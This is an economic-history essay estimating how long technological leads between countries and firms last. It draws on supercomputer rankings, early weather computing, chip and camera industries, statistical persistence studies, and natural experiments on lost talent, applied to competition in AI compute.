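In November 2006 the United States had 309 of the 500 supercomputers on the TOP500 list, or 62%, and China had 18. By November 2018 the United States had 109, or 22%, and China had 227, or 45%. But American machines were more powerful on average, so the United States still had 38% of the list's total performance against China's 31%, a lead ratio of only about 1.2. China had increased its count largely by buying American processors, which ran 108 of its 109 systems in November 2015.

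China's count of supercomputers on the TOP500 list peaked at 228 in November 2019, according to China Daily's *China ranks 1st in number of supercomputers* (2019). It halved within four years and kept falling. By November 2026 China again had 18 systems and the United States had 163, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026).

China's count fell twelvefold mostly because its institutions have largely stopped submitting results, not because Chinese supercomputing collapsed. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* describes the operators of clusters in China's national laboratories as boycotting the list, although they do run the test. The earlier twelvefold rise in China's count reflected real purchases.

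The decision to publish one result reduced the apparent American lead by a factor of fifteen. In June 2026 a supercomputer in Shenzhen called LineShine entered the list at number one, the first Chinese system to top it since 2017. By November the reported performance of American systems was about 3.1 times that of Chinese ones. Without LineShine, the ratio would have been about 47.

LineShine runs on a custom Chinese processor, so it is good evidence that China can build a very fast machine with its own designs, but weaker evidence about AI. On the HPL benchmark, it beat the best American system, El Capitan, by 2.2 exaflops to 1.8 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). AI work mostly uses shorter numbers, which specialised chips process much faster. On a test that allows them, El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops and LineShine 7.9, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at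 No. 1* (2026). Experts quoted in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) thought the result might be better evidence of Beijing's wish to demonstrate self-sufficiency than of China's position in AI.

The list has also become a less useful guide to anyone's computing power. Only 27 new systems joined in November 2026, the fewest ever, and total performance rose by 4.4% in six months. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes this to AI data centres, which are absorbing most new hardware. Their operators submit few results.

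### The race to forecast the weather by computer

Early computer weather forecasting is probably the closest historical parallel to AI, because countries competed for a few fast computers and the few people who knew how to use them. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) describes this competition in five countries, drawing mainly on earlier histories. In 1950, a team that included the mathematician John von Neumann published the first forecasts calculated on an electronic computer, which needed about 24 hours to produce a 24-hour forecast.

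In 1954, Sweden became the first country to produce computer weather forecasts in real time. The meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby had returned from the United States after the war and invited many former colleagues to join him. Sweden had intended to buy American computers, but in 1948 the State Department signalled that it would tightly control their export, so Swedish engineers built their own, borrowing heavily from von Neumann's design. Their second machine was running by December 1953 and was briefly the fastest in the world. Rossby persuaded the air force to pay for forecasts, and the first big trial came during military exercises with 45,000 troops.

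Sweden led the United States in computer weather forecasting by about a year. In 1953 the American civilian, air force and naval weather services set up a joint unit, which was issuing computer forecasts by 1955. American export controls had given Swedish engineers a reason to build their own computers. When the United States relaxed those controls in the 1960s, the Swedes lost much of their market, and competition from IBM helped to destroy their young computer industry.

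Japan had researchers working on computer weather forecasting years before it had a suitable computer. A group at Tokyo University was publishing research on the subject by 1950, but its members had to use a slow electromechanical calculator, and some took tutoring jobs to get by. The Japanese weather service did not get a suitable computer until 1959, and it began computer forecasting the same year because the skills were already there. By then Japan was losing some of this talent, as almost a dozen of the group's students emigrated to American universities during the 1950s and early 1960s.

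Britain had a large weather service and wartime experience with computers, but it wanted to support British manufacturers. The computer its weather service bought in 1959 was rated at 300 calculations a second, one-fortieth of the speed of Japan's new IBM. British researchers had also chosen a more realistic model of the atmosphere, which needed more computing. They did not produce routine forecasts until 1965, when a new director, John Mason, announced them a month after he started, although his staff had asked for another six to twelve months. Mason's push clearly mattered, but Britain had also just acquired a computer about 200 times as fast as the old one, so it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to management.

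Yang's figures for computing speed also show how much a lead ratio can jump when each country relies on one machine. The United States and Japan were level in 1959, when both had the same model of IBM computer. By 1962 the American machine was about 17 times as fast. In 1967 Japan installed one that was 50% faster than the American one, and a year later the United States was ahead by nearly ten to one. By 1973 the ratio was about 2.2. The measured American lead therefore depended heavily on the year chosen. National stocks of AI chips contain far more machines and should change more smoothly, but the ranking of the largest individual data centres could jump in the same way.

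The United States no longer leads in conventional weather forecasting. According to Yang, American models perform less well because NOAA, the US forecasting agency, has 8 petaflops of computing power available, compared with 30 for a European supercomputer. Three of the senior people who started the European forecasting centre in the 1970s had begun their careers on Rossby's project in Sweden, so the skills he brought together outlasted Sweden's lead in computers by decades.

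### Leads that lasted

No new country has taken the lead in memory chips since South Korea did. Lee and Malerba offer two technical reasons. The number of memory standards grew, which made the chips less interchangeable, and making both DRAM and flash memory gave companies cost advantages. Shin puts more weight on Samsung's skill at mass production. That skill won the lead and then protected it, because Samsung kept investing as its Japanese rivals had once done.

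When Shin was writing in 2015, the American company Intel had led in microprocessors, the chips that run computers' programs, since it created the first one in 1971. Shin suggests that microprocessors depend much more on design than memory chips do, although both need enormous capital. A rival with enough money could enter the memory chip business, but designing a good processor took experience that was harder to buy. Intel's position is now less secure. It supplied the processors for 53% of the supercomputers on the June 2026 list, down from 57% six months earlier, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Most of the rest came from AMD, which is also American, so a company can lose ground even when its country does not.

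Japan's lead in cameras survived an even greater technical change, from film to digital photography. Japanese companies had overtaken German ones by the mid-1960s with the single-lens reflex camera, which lets the photographer look through the same lens that takes the picture. It helped that a digital reflex camera had much in common with a film one, and that Japanese companies already knew a good deal about the electronics. Mirrorless cameras later threatened Canon and Nikon, but the main beneficiaries included Sony and Panasonic, which are also Japanese.

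In a more recent case, the Dutch company ASML passed its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon in the early 2000s. It is now the only company that sells extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. These machines took about two decades to develop. Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in ASML in 2012 to help pay for the work, and a few specialised suppliers make the most difficult parts. A rival would have to reproduce that network as well as the machine. American and Dutch export controls now keep these machines out of China, which gives Chinese engineers the same kind of reason to build their own that Swedish engineers had in 1948. However, their task is far harder, and the Swedish engineers had a published design to copy.

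TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for others to sell, owes its position partly to not competing with its customers. Shin describes how American designers of specialised chips, such as Qualcomm, handed their manufacturing to TSMC and its neighbour UMC, and considers the designers and manufacturers to share leadership in these chips. Because TSMC works for many designers, it produces at high volume and gets a lot of practice, which makes it harder for a newcomer to match its costs.

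### Time lags in strategic technologies

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tabulated when countries first acquired technologies such as the fission bomb and the satellite launcher. He wanted to know how far ahead of its nearest rival the first project to build a superintelligent machine might be.

The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb in 1949, about four years after the United States. It tested a hydrogen bomb nine months after the United States if one counts its more limited 1953 design, and three years after if one does not. The United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. In 1961 an American followed the first Soviet cosmonaut into space within a month, but no American reached orbit until 1962.

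These cases suggest a base-rate lag of a few weeks to about four years, but there are reasons to distrust even that wide range. The short lags are all between the same two superpowers, which were spending heavily to match each other, so the cases are hardly independent. The nearest follower is also known only afterwards, and other rivals can take much longer. China tested a fission bomb 19 years after the United States, launched a satellite more than 12 years after the Soviet Union, and put a person into orbit 42 years after the Soviet Union did. A forecast of when a particular rival would catch up could have been wrong by decades if it was based on the nearest follower's lag.

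A rival's first success is also weak evidence that it has caught up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did, but by then the United States had a stockpile, so its lead ratio in weapons was enormous. Soviet spies had also learned much about the American design, and the lag would probably have been longer without that information. Bostrom's dates are useful mainly as a warning that a determined rival can repeat a breakthrough within a few years. They are little help in judging how quickly a country could match another's stock of chips.

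### How long leads last, and which ones get studied

The table lists the cases in which a clear leader emerged. For leads that had not ended, the time is counted up to the year shown. Dates marked "about" depend on the measure used.

| Field | New leader (previous leader) | Year | Time in front | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | Japan (United States) | about 1982 | 11 years | Steady investment, better quality |
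| Memory chips | South Korea (Japan) | 1993 | 23 years by 2016 | Mass production, trade agreement |
| Mobile phones | Nokia (Motorola) | 1998 | 14 years | Digital standard |
| Mobile phones | Samsung (Nokia) | 2012 | 4 years by 2016 | Smartphones |
| Cameras | Japan (Germany) | about 1965 | 51 years by 2016 | New type of camera |
| Regional jets | Bombardier (Fokker) | 1995 | 10 years | Demand for 50-seat aircraft |
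| Regional jets | Embraer (Bombardier) | 2005 | 11 years by 2016 | Demand for larger aircraft |
| Steel | Japan (United States) | 1980 | 18 years | New furnace, cheap licence |
| Steel | POSCO (Nippon Steel) | 1998 | 18 years by 2016 | Cheap modern equipment |
| Wine | Australia, US and others (France, Italy) | about 1995 | 10 years | New exporting countries |
| Wine | France, Italy (Australia, US and others) | about 2005 | 11 years by 2016 | Recovery of older producers |
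| Shipbuilding | Japan (Britain) | 1956 | about 44 years | Modern yards, lower wages |
| Shipbuilding | South Korea (Japan) | about 2000 | about 10 years | Large yards, state-backed credit |
| Shipbuilding | China (South Korea) | about 2010 | 16 years by 2026 | Subsidy, lower wages |
| Solar panels | China (Japan, Germany) | about 2008 | 18 years by 2026 | Cheap finance, foreign demand |
| Supercomputers, by number | China (United States) | 2017 | 5½ years | Purchases of American processors |
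| Supercomputers, by number | United States (China) | 2023 | 3 years by 2026 | China's reduced reporting |
| Microprocessors | Intel (none) | 1971 | 44 years by 2015 | Experience in design |
| Lithography | ASML (Nikon, Canon) | about 2002 | 24 years by 2026 | Long development, unique suppliers |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC (none) | 1987 | 39 years by 2026 | High volume, many customers |

In the six industries that Lee and Malerba cover, five leaders had gained the lead and lost it again by 2016: Japan in memory chips, Japan in steel, Nokia, Bombardier, and the newer wine countries. They had led for about 13 years on average, but that average leaves out the leaders who were still in front. With their years included, the six industries had about 180 years of leadership and five losses, or one loss for every 36 years of leadership, which is nearly three times as long as the average completed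 lead.

Even 36 years may underestimate how long a lead lasts in a typical industry. Lee and Malerba wanted to explain changes in leadership, so they chose industries where the leader had changed. Industries where one country stayed in front for decades are less likely to be studied. The estimate also leaves out the original leaders, such as the American steelmakers, and rests on only five losses of leadership.

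Failed followers are just as easy to overlook. Lee and Malerba mention Ireland's software industry, which began to catch up with the American one and then stalled, and say several other latecomers have done the same. Britain and Sweden both spent heavily on computer industries that could not compete with IBM. A list of successful challengers omits these cases, a weakness it shares with Gerschenkron's theory, which was also drawn from successes.

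How quickly a follower catches up may also depend on how often products change. Samsung took the lead in memory with the 4M chip, three generations after Korea's first commercial DRAM, and new generations arrived every three or four years. If learning a business takes a certain number of product generations rather than years, a follower could catch up sooner where products change more often. It would also have to find the money for each new generation sooner.

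## Statistical studies of how long firms and countries stay ahead

The figure of one lost lead for every 36 years came from industries that Lee and Malerba chose because their leaders had changed. Statistical studies reduce this selection bias by following large numbers of firms, industries or countries, including those where little changed. Some count how many leaders lose their lead, and others measure how much of an advantage disappears each year.

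Half-lives make these results easier to compare. If an advantage shrinks by a fraction r each year, its half-life is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − r) years, so an advantage that shrinks by 10% a year has a half-life of 6.6 years. The formula also works for a group of leaders if r is the fraction that lose their place each year. The half-life is then the time until rivals have overtaken half of the leaders, though the other half may have kept their full lead.

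### Market leaders

Economists have long disagreed about whether market leaders usually stay in front. John Sutton pointed out in *Market Share Dynamics and the ‘Persistence of Leadership’ Debate* (Sutton, 2004) that nobody had said how long a lead had to last to count as long, so a 20-year lead could support either view. He proposed comparing real leads with a random walk, in which the gap between the two largest firms is as likely to widen as to narrow, whatever its size.

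If the gap between two firms follows a random walk, one can lead for decades without being better than its rival in any lasting way. If the gap starts at three times the standard deviation of its yearly changes, the chance that the rival draws level within t years is about 2 × [1 − Φ(3/√t)], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That chance is 18% within five years and 34% within ten, and it reaches 50% only after about 20 years. If the initial gap is twice as large, reaching 50% takes four times as long, or about 80 years.

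Sutton tested real leads against this benchmark using market shares he assembled for 45 Japanese manufacturing industries, including beer, cash registers and colour film, from 1974 to 1999. He chose Japan partly because mergers are rare there, and only one merger in his data involved leading firms. In most of these industries, the leader's gains did not tend to come at the runner-up's expense. The correlation between the yearly changes in their shares was only 0.01. The variance of these changes rises in proportion to a firm's share, so a firm with 40% of a market has swings about twice as large, in percentage points, as a firm with 10%, but only half as large relative to its size.

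Sutton used the actual changes in each industry to simulate random walks. The runner-up had overtaken the leader in 9 of the 45 industries within five years of his starting date, and in 11 within fifteen years. The simulations predicted 8.2 and 14.7. The shortfall at fifteen years could easily be chance, because 11 is within the simulations' expected range of 9.4 to 18.9. But when he repeated the exercise from other starting dates, the results fell outside the expected range in two of four cases.

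He also looked at 18 industries in which the two leading firms had drawn level at some point. In a random walk, the two firms would have a 50% chance of crossing again in the second half of the remaining period, so he expected this in nine industries, but it happened in five. Firms that pulled ahead apparently stayed ahead somewhat longer than luck alone would explain, though this result only just reached statistical significance.

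In the version he published in 2007, Sutton claimed only that at least some industries keep their leaders for longer than the benchmark predicts. He thought the average depended heavily on which industries he had included, and he found no single mechanism that explained why leaders lasted. New products came out rapidly in both cash registers and margarine, for instance, but market shares swung widely in one and barely moved in the other. A clearer result was that no company that entered one of these industries during the period overtook its leader.

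Eleven of the 45 leaders lost their place within fifteen years, which would imply a half-life of 37 years if the rate of loss were constant. But nine of the losses came in the first five years, a pace that implies a half-life of about 16 years, and only two came in the next ten, which implies about 120. The rate probably fell because the leaders who lost their place early had been only slightly ahead. An average half-life is therefore a poor guide to any one company's prospects unless one also knows how large its lead is compared with the usual yearly swings.

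*The persistence of market leadership* (Kato and Honjo, 2007) also studied Japanese manufacturing and found that leaders kept first place for 20 years on average, counting from 1975. Leads lasted longer in industries that needed a lot of capital or had legal cartels. They were less secure where demand was volatile, imports were important or firms spent heavily on research. AI development needs a lot of both capital and research, so these findings have opposite implications for how long AI leads last.

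Figures for a whole industry can hide changes among its leaders. Davies and Geroski (2000), in *Changes In Concentration, Turbulence, And The Dynamics Of Market Shares*, followed more than 200 leading British firms from 1979 to 1986. The largest firms' combined share of an industry was usually fairly stable, but the shares of individual firms moved considerably. Similarly, a few companies could keep owning most of the world's AI compute while their ranking changes.

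How a market is defined also affects the results. Sutton defined industries narrowly, separating colour film from black-and-white, and included only those with consistent records covering at least 23 years. A company could stay first in film while its customers switched to digital cameras, and the data would show no loss of leadership. Requiring long records also excluded markets that appeared or disappeared during the period. Both choices probably make leads look safer than they are in a young industry.

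### Whether turnover has slowed since 2000

According to *Declining Industrial Dynamism* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2020), the risk that leading American companies would be displaced rose for several decades after 1970 and then fell sharply from about 2000. In *How Big Companies Use Technology To Stifle Competition*, Bessen writes that the chance that one of an industry's four largest firms would drop out of the top four within four years fell from over 20% to around 10%.

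A 20% chance over four years implies a half-life of 4 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 12 years. At 10%, the half-life is 26 years. These figures measure something weaker than leadership in Sutton's sense, because a firm loses its position only when it drops out of the top four, and a fall from first to fourth doesn't count. According to a summary by Kevin Michel, turnover among the top 100 American firms shows a similar rise and fall.

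Bessen and his co-authors attribute most of the decline to software that large companies develop for their own use, such as Walmart's systems for managing its stock. Companies now spend more than $240 billion a year on such software, up from $19 billion in 1985, and the four largest firms in each industry have increased their spending eightfold since 2000. In *Declining Industrial Disruption* (2021), they considered mergers, research spending and lobbying as other explanations, but found that the gaps between top and second-tier firms on these measures did not change when turnover did. They think the effect of software is causal. Research summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute fits this account, attributing at least half of the decline in American business dynamism since 1980 to knowledge spreading more slowly between firms.

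If they are right, private AI systems could protect a leading company in much the same way. But a company can also sell access to what it has built, and a rival that can rent the leader's technology is less likely to be shut out by it. Bessen gives the example of Amazon, which opened its computing infrastructure to customers and created the cloud industry, greatly benefiting small startups.

Not all studies find that large firms have become more secure. *The Changing Structure of Corporate Profits* (Frank and Gao, 2025) examined US public companies from 1971 to 2022 and found that the largest had grown bigger and more profitable relative to the typical firm, but were no more likely to last. About 30% of firms in the top fifth exited within five years, both in the early decades and in recent ones. At that rate, half would be gone in just under ten years. The number of new companies entering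 did fall sharply after 2000.

The two findings can both be true. Bessen and his co-authors rank firms within each industry, whereas Frank and Gao group them across the whole economy. A company can also leave the stock market because it is bought, which need not mean that it has lost its lead. So it would be premature to assume that leads in general now last twice as long as in the 1990s.

### Why profits fade faster than positions

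Exceptional profits usually disappear much sooner than market leadership. Fama and French (2000), in *Forecasting Profitability and Earnings*, estimated that profitability returns towards its mean at about 38% a year. Their sample averaged 2,304 firms a year from 1964 to 1995, according to *Classic Research* (LeCompte). At that rate, half the gap between a firm's profitability and the mean closes in about 1.5 years, and about 9% is left after five years.

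Fama and French also found that profitability returns to the mean faster from below than from above, and faster when it is far from the mean in either direction. A company with unusually high profits may therefore lose much of the excess quickly and keep the rest for longer than a constant rate of 38% a year would suggest.

Other research has found differences in profitability that last for decades. In *Profits in the Long Run* (1986), Dennis Mueller used data on the 1,000 largest American manufacturers in 1950 and 1972. Companies with persistently high profits tended to have large market shares and differentiated products. For some of them, Mueller projected long-run profits at least 50% above the average. Sutton notes that Mueller openly described his conclusion about the persistence of profits as a subjective judgement.

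Returns can revert quickly while differences between companies last, if companies revert to different long-run levels. Suppose the average return is 10%, and a company that normally earns 14% has an exceptional year in which it earns 24%. If the gap between its return and its own normal level shrinks by 38% a year, it will earn about 20% the next year and 18% the year after. The excess from the good year will be nearly gone within five years, but the company will still earn the four points above average that come from its strong market position.

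Part of the apparent reversion may be regression to the mean. Some of the most profitable companies in a given year will be there because of luck or unusual accounting, and they will look more ordinary the next year even if no rival has caught up. Suppose that 38% of the variation in measured profits is random noise and the rest is permanent. The selected companies' advantage will then fall to 62% of its original size the next year, as Fama and French's rate implies, but it will stay at 62% after that. With steady erosion at the same rate, it would fall to 38% after two years. Checking the second year is a simple way to distinguish noise from erosion, and a sensible precaution before concluding that an AI company's lead is collapsing after a record quarter.

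The records also tend to over-represent companies that survived. *Profit Persistence in the "Very" Long Run* compares 85 American companies that survived from 1950 to 1999 with 72 that did not. Profits behaved more competitively among the companies that disappeared, so a study of survivors alone would exaggerate how long high profits last. But differences in profits persisted in both groups, so survivorship bias does not fully explain Mueller's result.

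### Countries catching up

Studies of countries mostly measure output per person or per worker, which changes much more slowly than company profits. The best-known estimate, from *Convergence* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1992), is that the gap between poorer and richer economies closes by about 2% a year. In income data going back to 1840, poorer American states tended to catch up with richer ones at roughly this rate. Poorer countries did not catch up in general, and a similar rate appeared among them only once differences in factors such as schooling were taken into account.

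Each country closes about 2% a year of the distance to its own long-run level, which may be far below the leader's. Economists call this conditional convergence. It can leave a lasting gap between countries, as in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, and it resembles Abramovitz's idea that catching up depends on social capability.

At 2% a year, the half-life is 0.693 / 0.02, or about 35 years. This version of the formula treats the gap as closing continuously, as economists usually do for countries. The gap is the logarithm of the ratio between two countries, so when it halves, the ratio falls to its square root. If both countries have the same long-run level, a ratio of 7.2 falls to 2.7 after 35 years and 1.6 after 70. Even this requires the follower to grow about four percentage points a year faster than the leader at the start.

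Manufacturing is an exception to the rule that catching up depends on a country's other circumstances. *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing* (Rodrik, 2013) compares output per worker in manufacturing industries in 118 countries. Industries that started further behind increased their productivity faster, even without controlling for schooling or institutions. Rodrik's main estimate was that the productivity gap closed by 2.9% a year, a rate that would halve it in 24 years. Whole economies did not catch up at this rate, largely because manufacturing employs so few people in poor countries.

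*Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) extended the older studies by about 25 years and found that poor countries had, on average, been catching up with rich ones since about 2000, even without adjusting for differences in their circumstances. Growth had slowed in the leading countries and sped up in the followers. The gap was still closing at less than 1% a year, a rate at which halving it would take more than 69 years. The same test had shown no catching up in earlier decades, so estimates of this kind depend heavily on the period studied.

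The results also depend on which countries are in the sample. In the 1980s, William Baumol found strong convergence among sixteen industrial countries over more than a century. Bradford DeLong objected in 1988 that the sample contained only countries already known to have become rich, which made convergence almost inevitable. When he chose countries by how rich they had been in 1870, the convergence largely disappeared.

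Another approach is to measure how long countries take to adopt a new technology. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag varied widely between countries and was shorter for newer technologies. The lag behind the first country to use a technology would be shorter than the lag from its invention.

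Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had narrowed the delay in adopting technologies, but had fallen further behind rich ones in how intensively they used them. Similarly, a country could train a capable AI model within months of the leader and still have far fewer chips to run it on.

### Which base rate to use

The rates of 38% and 2% a year measure different things, so they do not conflict. A company's profit rate can drop in a single bad year even if the company keeps its factories, staff and customers. A country's output per worker depends on education, equipment and institutions that take decades to build. A company could easily lose half of its excess profit in eighteen months while its home country's productivity lead took 35 years to halve.

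| Source | What halves | Rate per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fama and French | Excess profitability | 38% | 1.5 years |
| Bessen, before the fall | Number of firms still in the top four | about 5% | 12 years |
| Bessen, recent | Number of firms still in the top four | about 2.6% | 26 years |
| Sutton, over fifteen years | Number of leaders not yet overtaken by the runner-up | 1.9% | 37 years |
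| Rodrik | Productivity gap in manufacturing | 2.9% | 24 years |
| Barro and Sala-i-Martin | Gap in income, after adjustments | 2% | 35 years |

Sutton's results are the fairest starting point for judging how long a company will stay ahead of its nearest rival, because they count leaders that stayed in front as well as those that fell, and they concern relative position instead of profit. About one leader in five lost first place to the runner-up within five years, and one in four within fifteen. The risk is probably higher in AI, a young industry with heavy research spending. It is also higher for a leader that is only just ahead. If one company has been growing reliably faster than another, the time to parity is a better guide than these averages, because a random walk has no trend.

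For a country, Rodrik's estimate is the closest match because it concerns individual industries and doesn't assume that the follower already has good schools or institutions. But it measures how quickly a country's industries become more productive, and a country can simply buy AI compute, so shares of compute can change much sooner. A country's ability to buy a large share of new compute could plausibly last for decades, because it depends on things that change more slowly, such as access to capital, skilled people and the companies that make the chips.

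## Natural experiments: sudden losses of talent and interrupted trade

Half-lives describe how fast leads usually fade, but not why. If an AI company loses a third of its researchers and its models then fall behind, the trend alone can't show whether the departures caused the decline or the researchers left because they could see it coming.

Economists try to get around this by finding an outside shock, such as a war or a change in the law, that hit some universities, firms or regions harder than others for reasons unrelated to how well they were doing. The usual calculation, called difference in differences, subtracts the change among those the shock spared from the change among those it hit. If output falls from 100 papers a year to 70 in departments that lost scientists, and from 100 to 90 in departments that lost none, the estimated effect of the loss is 20 papers, because the other 10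 would probably have disappeared anyway. This assumes that both groups were on the same course before the shock, which researchers can partly check against earlier years.

The method can also overstate a national loss. It measures a difference between two groups within a country or a profession, so if the second group gained at the expense of the first, the estimate will be larger than the loss to the country as a whole.

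### People and buildings at German universities

After 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from the universities, and during the war Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) used both shocks to compare science departments in Germany and Austria. Some departments lost many scientists and others none, depending largely on how many Jewish scientists they had employed. Bombing was so inaccurate that the damage to any one department was mostly due to chance.

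Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, four times the 0.05 drop from losing 10% of its buildings. If departments' output followed a bell curve, a median department would have fallen to about the 42nd percentile after losing the scientists and the 48th after losing the buildings. The loss of star scientists did the most harm. The bombed departments had recovered by the 1960s, but departments that had dismissed scientists were still producing less in 1980, nearly half a century after the dismissals.

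Surprisingly, the damage outlasted the Nazi government by 35 years. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, cite two other studies by Waldinger that help to explain why. Doctoral students suffered when their eminent supervisors left, but colleagues who stayed were no less productive than before. The departments lost part of the next generation as well as the output of those who had gone, and they probably found it harder to attract equally good replacements.

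If AI chips are like buildings, a leader should worry more about keeping its researchers than about losing hardware. This view has some merit, because chips of the same model are interchangeable and a fast-growing stock makes up for a single loss much sooner than German universities got new laboratories. A company that loses 10 of its 100 units of compute, but still adds the 200 it had planned for that year, ends up with 290 instead of 300, a shortfall of 3.3%. If it planned to triple its stock again the next year and adds those 600 units too, the shortfall falls to about 1%.

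But Waldinger's result is about damage to an existing stock, which is very different from the limits export controls put on buying new chips. If a company's stock would have grown from 100 units to 300 in one year and 900 in two, a company that can't buy any chips stays at 100. German universities could get bricks and instruments from many suppliers after the war, whereas the most advanced chips depend on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. Old chips don't help much, since the median Nvidia chip drops out of frontier training within about four years of its release.

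Equipment also mattered less to science in the 1930s than it does now. A mathematician could work without a laboratory, while chips are a frontier AI developer's largest expense. More recent evidence from other fields conflicts with Waldinger's. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes a study of fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment produced substantially less research, and the drop persisted. A cluster of AI chips seems more like specialised equipment than a lecture hall, so the quick recovery of bombed departments is weak evidence that a compute shortage would be temporary.

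The dismissals may be a better guide to AI, because a leading researcher's value still lies partly in the people he or she attracts and trains. But it is doubtful that the same time scale applies. German universities filled their chairs slowly, from a pool of candidates that the government had just shrunk, but an AI company can offer a rival's researchers more money and have them at work within months. When researchers move between two companies in the same country, the country's lead over foreign rivals need not change.

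### What the receiving country gained

Many of the dismissed chemists went to the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) asked whether American inventors then patented more in the émigrés' fields. They compared these fields with those of other German chemists, because German chemistry had led the world and American patenting might have been growing in all the fields where Germans were strong. The comparison covered 166 classes of technology, according to the economists' summary for the Cato Institute.

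Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields after 1933 and stayed high into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014). Because the émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow in America anyway, Moser and her co-authors also used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when none of them could have been planning an American career. They again found a substantial increase.

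Most of the gain came from new inventors who entered the émigrés' fields. Americans already working there did not become noticeably more productive. This fits Waldinger's finding that the colleagues of dismissed scientists were no less productive afterwards. In both cases, eminent scientists seem to have influenced who joined a field more than they influenced their existing colleagues. The benefit to a country that gains researchers this way should build up over years, as new inventors train.

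The arrival of Soviet mathematicians in America after 1992 turned out less well for the mathematicians already there. The Soviet government had restricted contact with Western scientists for decades, and the two countries had come to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper, but only 0.06 in statistics. Hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to collapse, and when it did, American mathematicians in some fields suddenly had many new competitors and colleagues, while those in other fields had very few. Borjas and Doran compared the two groups, using the publication records of 29,392 American mathematicians.

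They estimate that an American mathematician whose fields had matched the Soviet pattern perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose fields had been unrelated to it. Over the 17 years from 1992 to 2008, that comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of the 6.8 that the average American mathematician published. Few Americans overlapped so completely, so the typical loss was smaller. The effect was about as large in 2000 to 2008 as it had been in the 1990s.

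Borjas and Doran attribute this mainly to a shortage of jobs and of readers' attention. Citizens of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13% of newly hired mathematics faculty in one 1991–92 survey, and unemployment among new American PhDs in mathematics reached 12%. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for those the Americans no longer wrote. Borjas and Doran found no sign that American mathematics as a whole had grown much.

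Knowledge did spread, however. The share of American citations that went to Soviet work roughly tripled after 1990. Citations to Soviet papers from before the collapse rose to about 40% above their earlier trend, although many of these papers had long been available to American mathematicians in translation. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, before a visiting Soviet mathematician helped him. Many Americans needed personal contact to use results that had already been published.

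The Soviet case also shows how far a head count can understate a loss of talent. Of the 12,224 Soviet mathematicians in the data, 1,051 (under 9%) emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. But the émigrés had written about 15% of the group's papers between 1978 and 1991, and those papers received roughly a third of the citations. These two shares probably exaggerate the gap somewhat. Borjas and Doran counted people as émigrés only if they kept publishing after 1992, which leaves out any who emigrated and gave up research. Many of the citations also date from after the move, when the émigrés were better known in the West.

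The scarcity of other resources may determine whether a country gains from new talent, as American chemistry did, or only redistributes its output, as American mathematics did. Industry could hire more chemists as it found uses for them, while the number of mathematics posts barely changed. In AI, compute could be the limiting resource, as posts were in mathematics. If a laboratory hires outstanding researchers but has no more chips to give them, their experiments will displace someone else's. But the leading developers have been increasing their compute several-fold each year, so new researchers usually join a laboratory that has more to share.

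### Jobs that follow the workers

A country can also lose research without losing any companies. Many foreign engineers and scientists in the United States work on H-1B visas. The government limits how many of these visas it issues, and it sharply lowered the limit in 2004. Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, linked visa records to data on the foreign operations of American multinationals and compared companies that had relied heavily on these visas with those that had not.

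After the visa cut, employment at foreign affiliates grew 27% more at the companies that depended on the visas, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020). For every visa the government refused, the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad, and the most globalised ones hired 0.9. Most of the growth was in China, India and Canada, and jobs that involved research were affected most. The remaining jobs did not necessarily go to Americans, since companies may have left some of them empty.

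A visa refusal can reduce a country's lead in talent while leaving a company's lead almost intact. If the company employs the person at a foreign affiliate instead, it keeps most of the skills but has to manage them from further away. The home country largely loses those skills, and the country where the affiliate is gains them.

AI research should be easy to move in this way, because a researcher in Toronto can run experiments on chips in Texas. But offices abroad make a big difference in Glennon's results, and a young AI company may have few and may be reluctant to do its most secret work overseas. Her estimates count all skilled employees alike, so they can't show whether the few researchers who matter most to a frontier developer would accept a job in another country or go to a competitor.

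### French cotton behind the blockade

In the mid-eighteenth century, Britain and France had cotton industries of about the same size. Then British inventors mechanised spinning. By 1790 Britain had about 18,000 spinning jennies and France about 900, a lead ratio of 20. To protect this lead, Britain banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. The French obtained drawings of the machines anyway and hired British engineers to explain them. One mill owner in Toulouse recruited twelve, and lost four of them to other French firms once his mill was finished. Machine-spun yarn still cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London.

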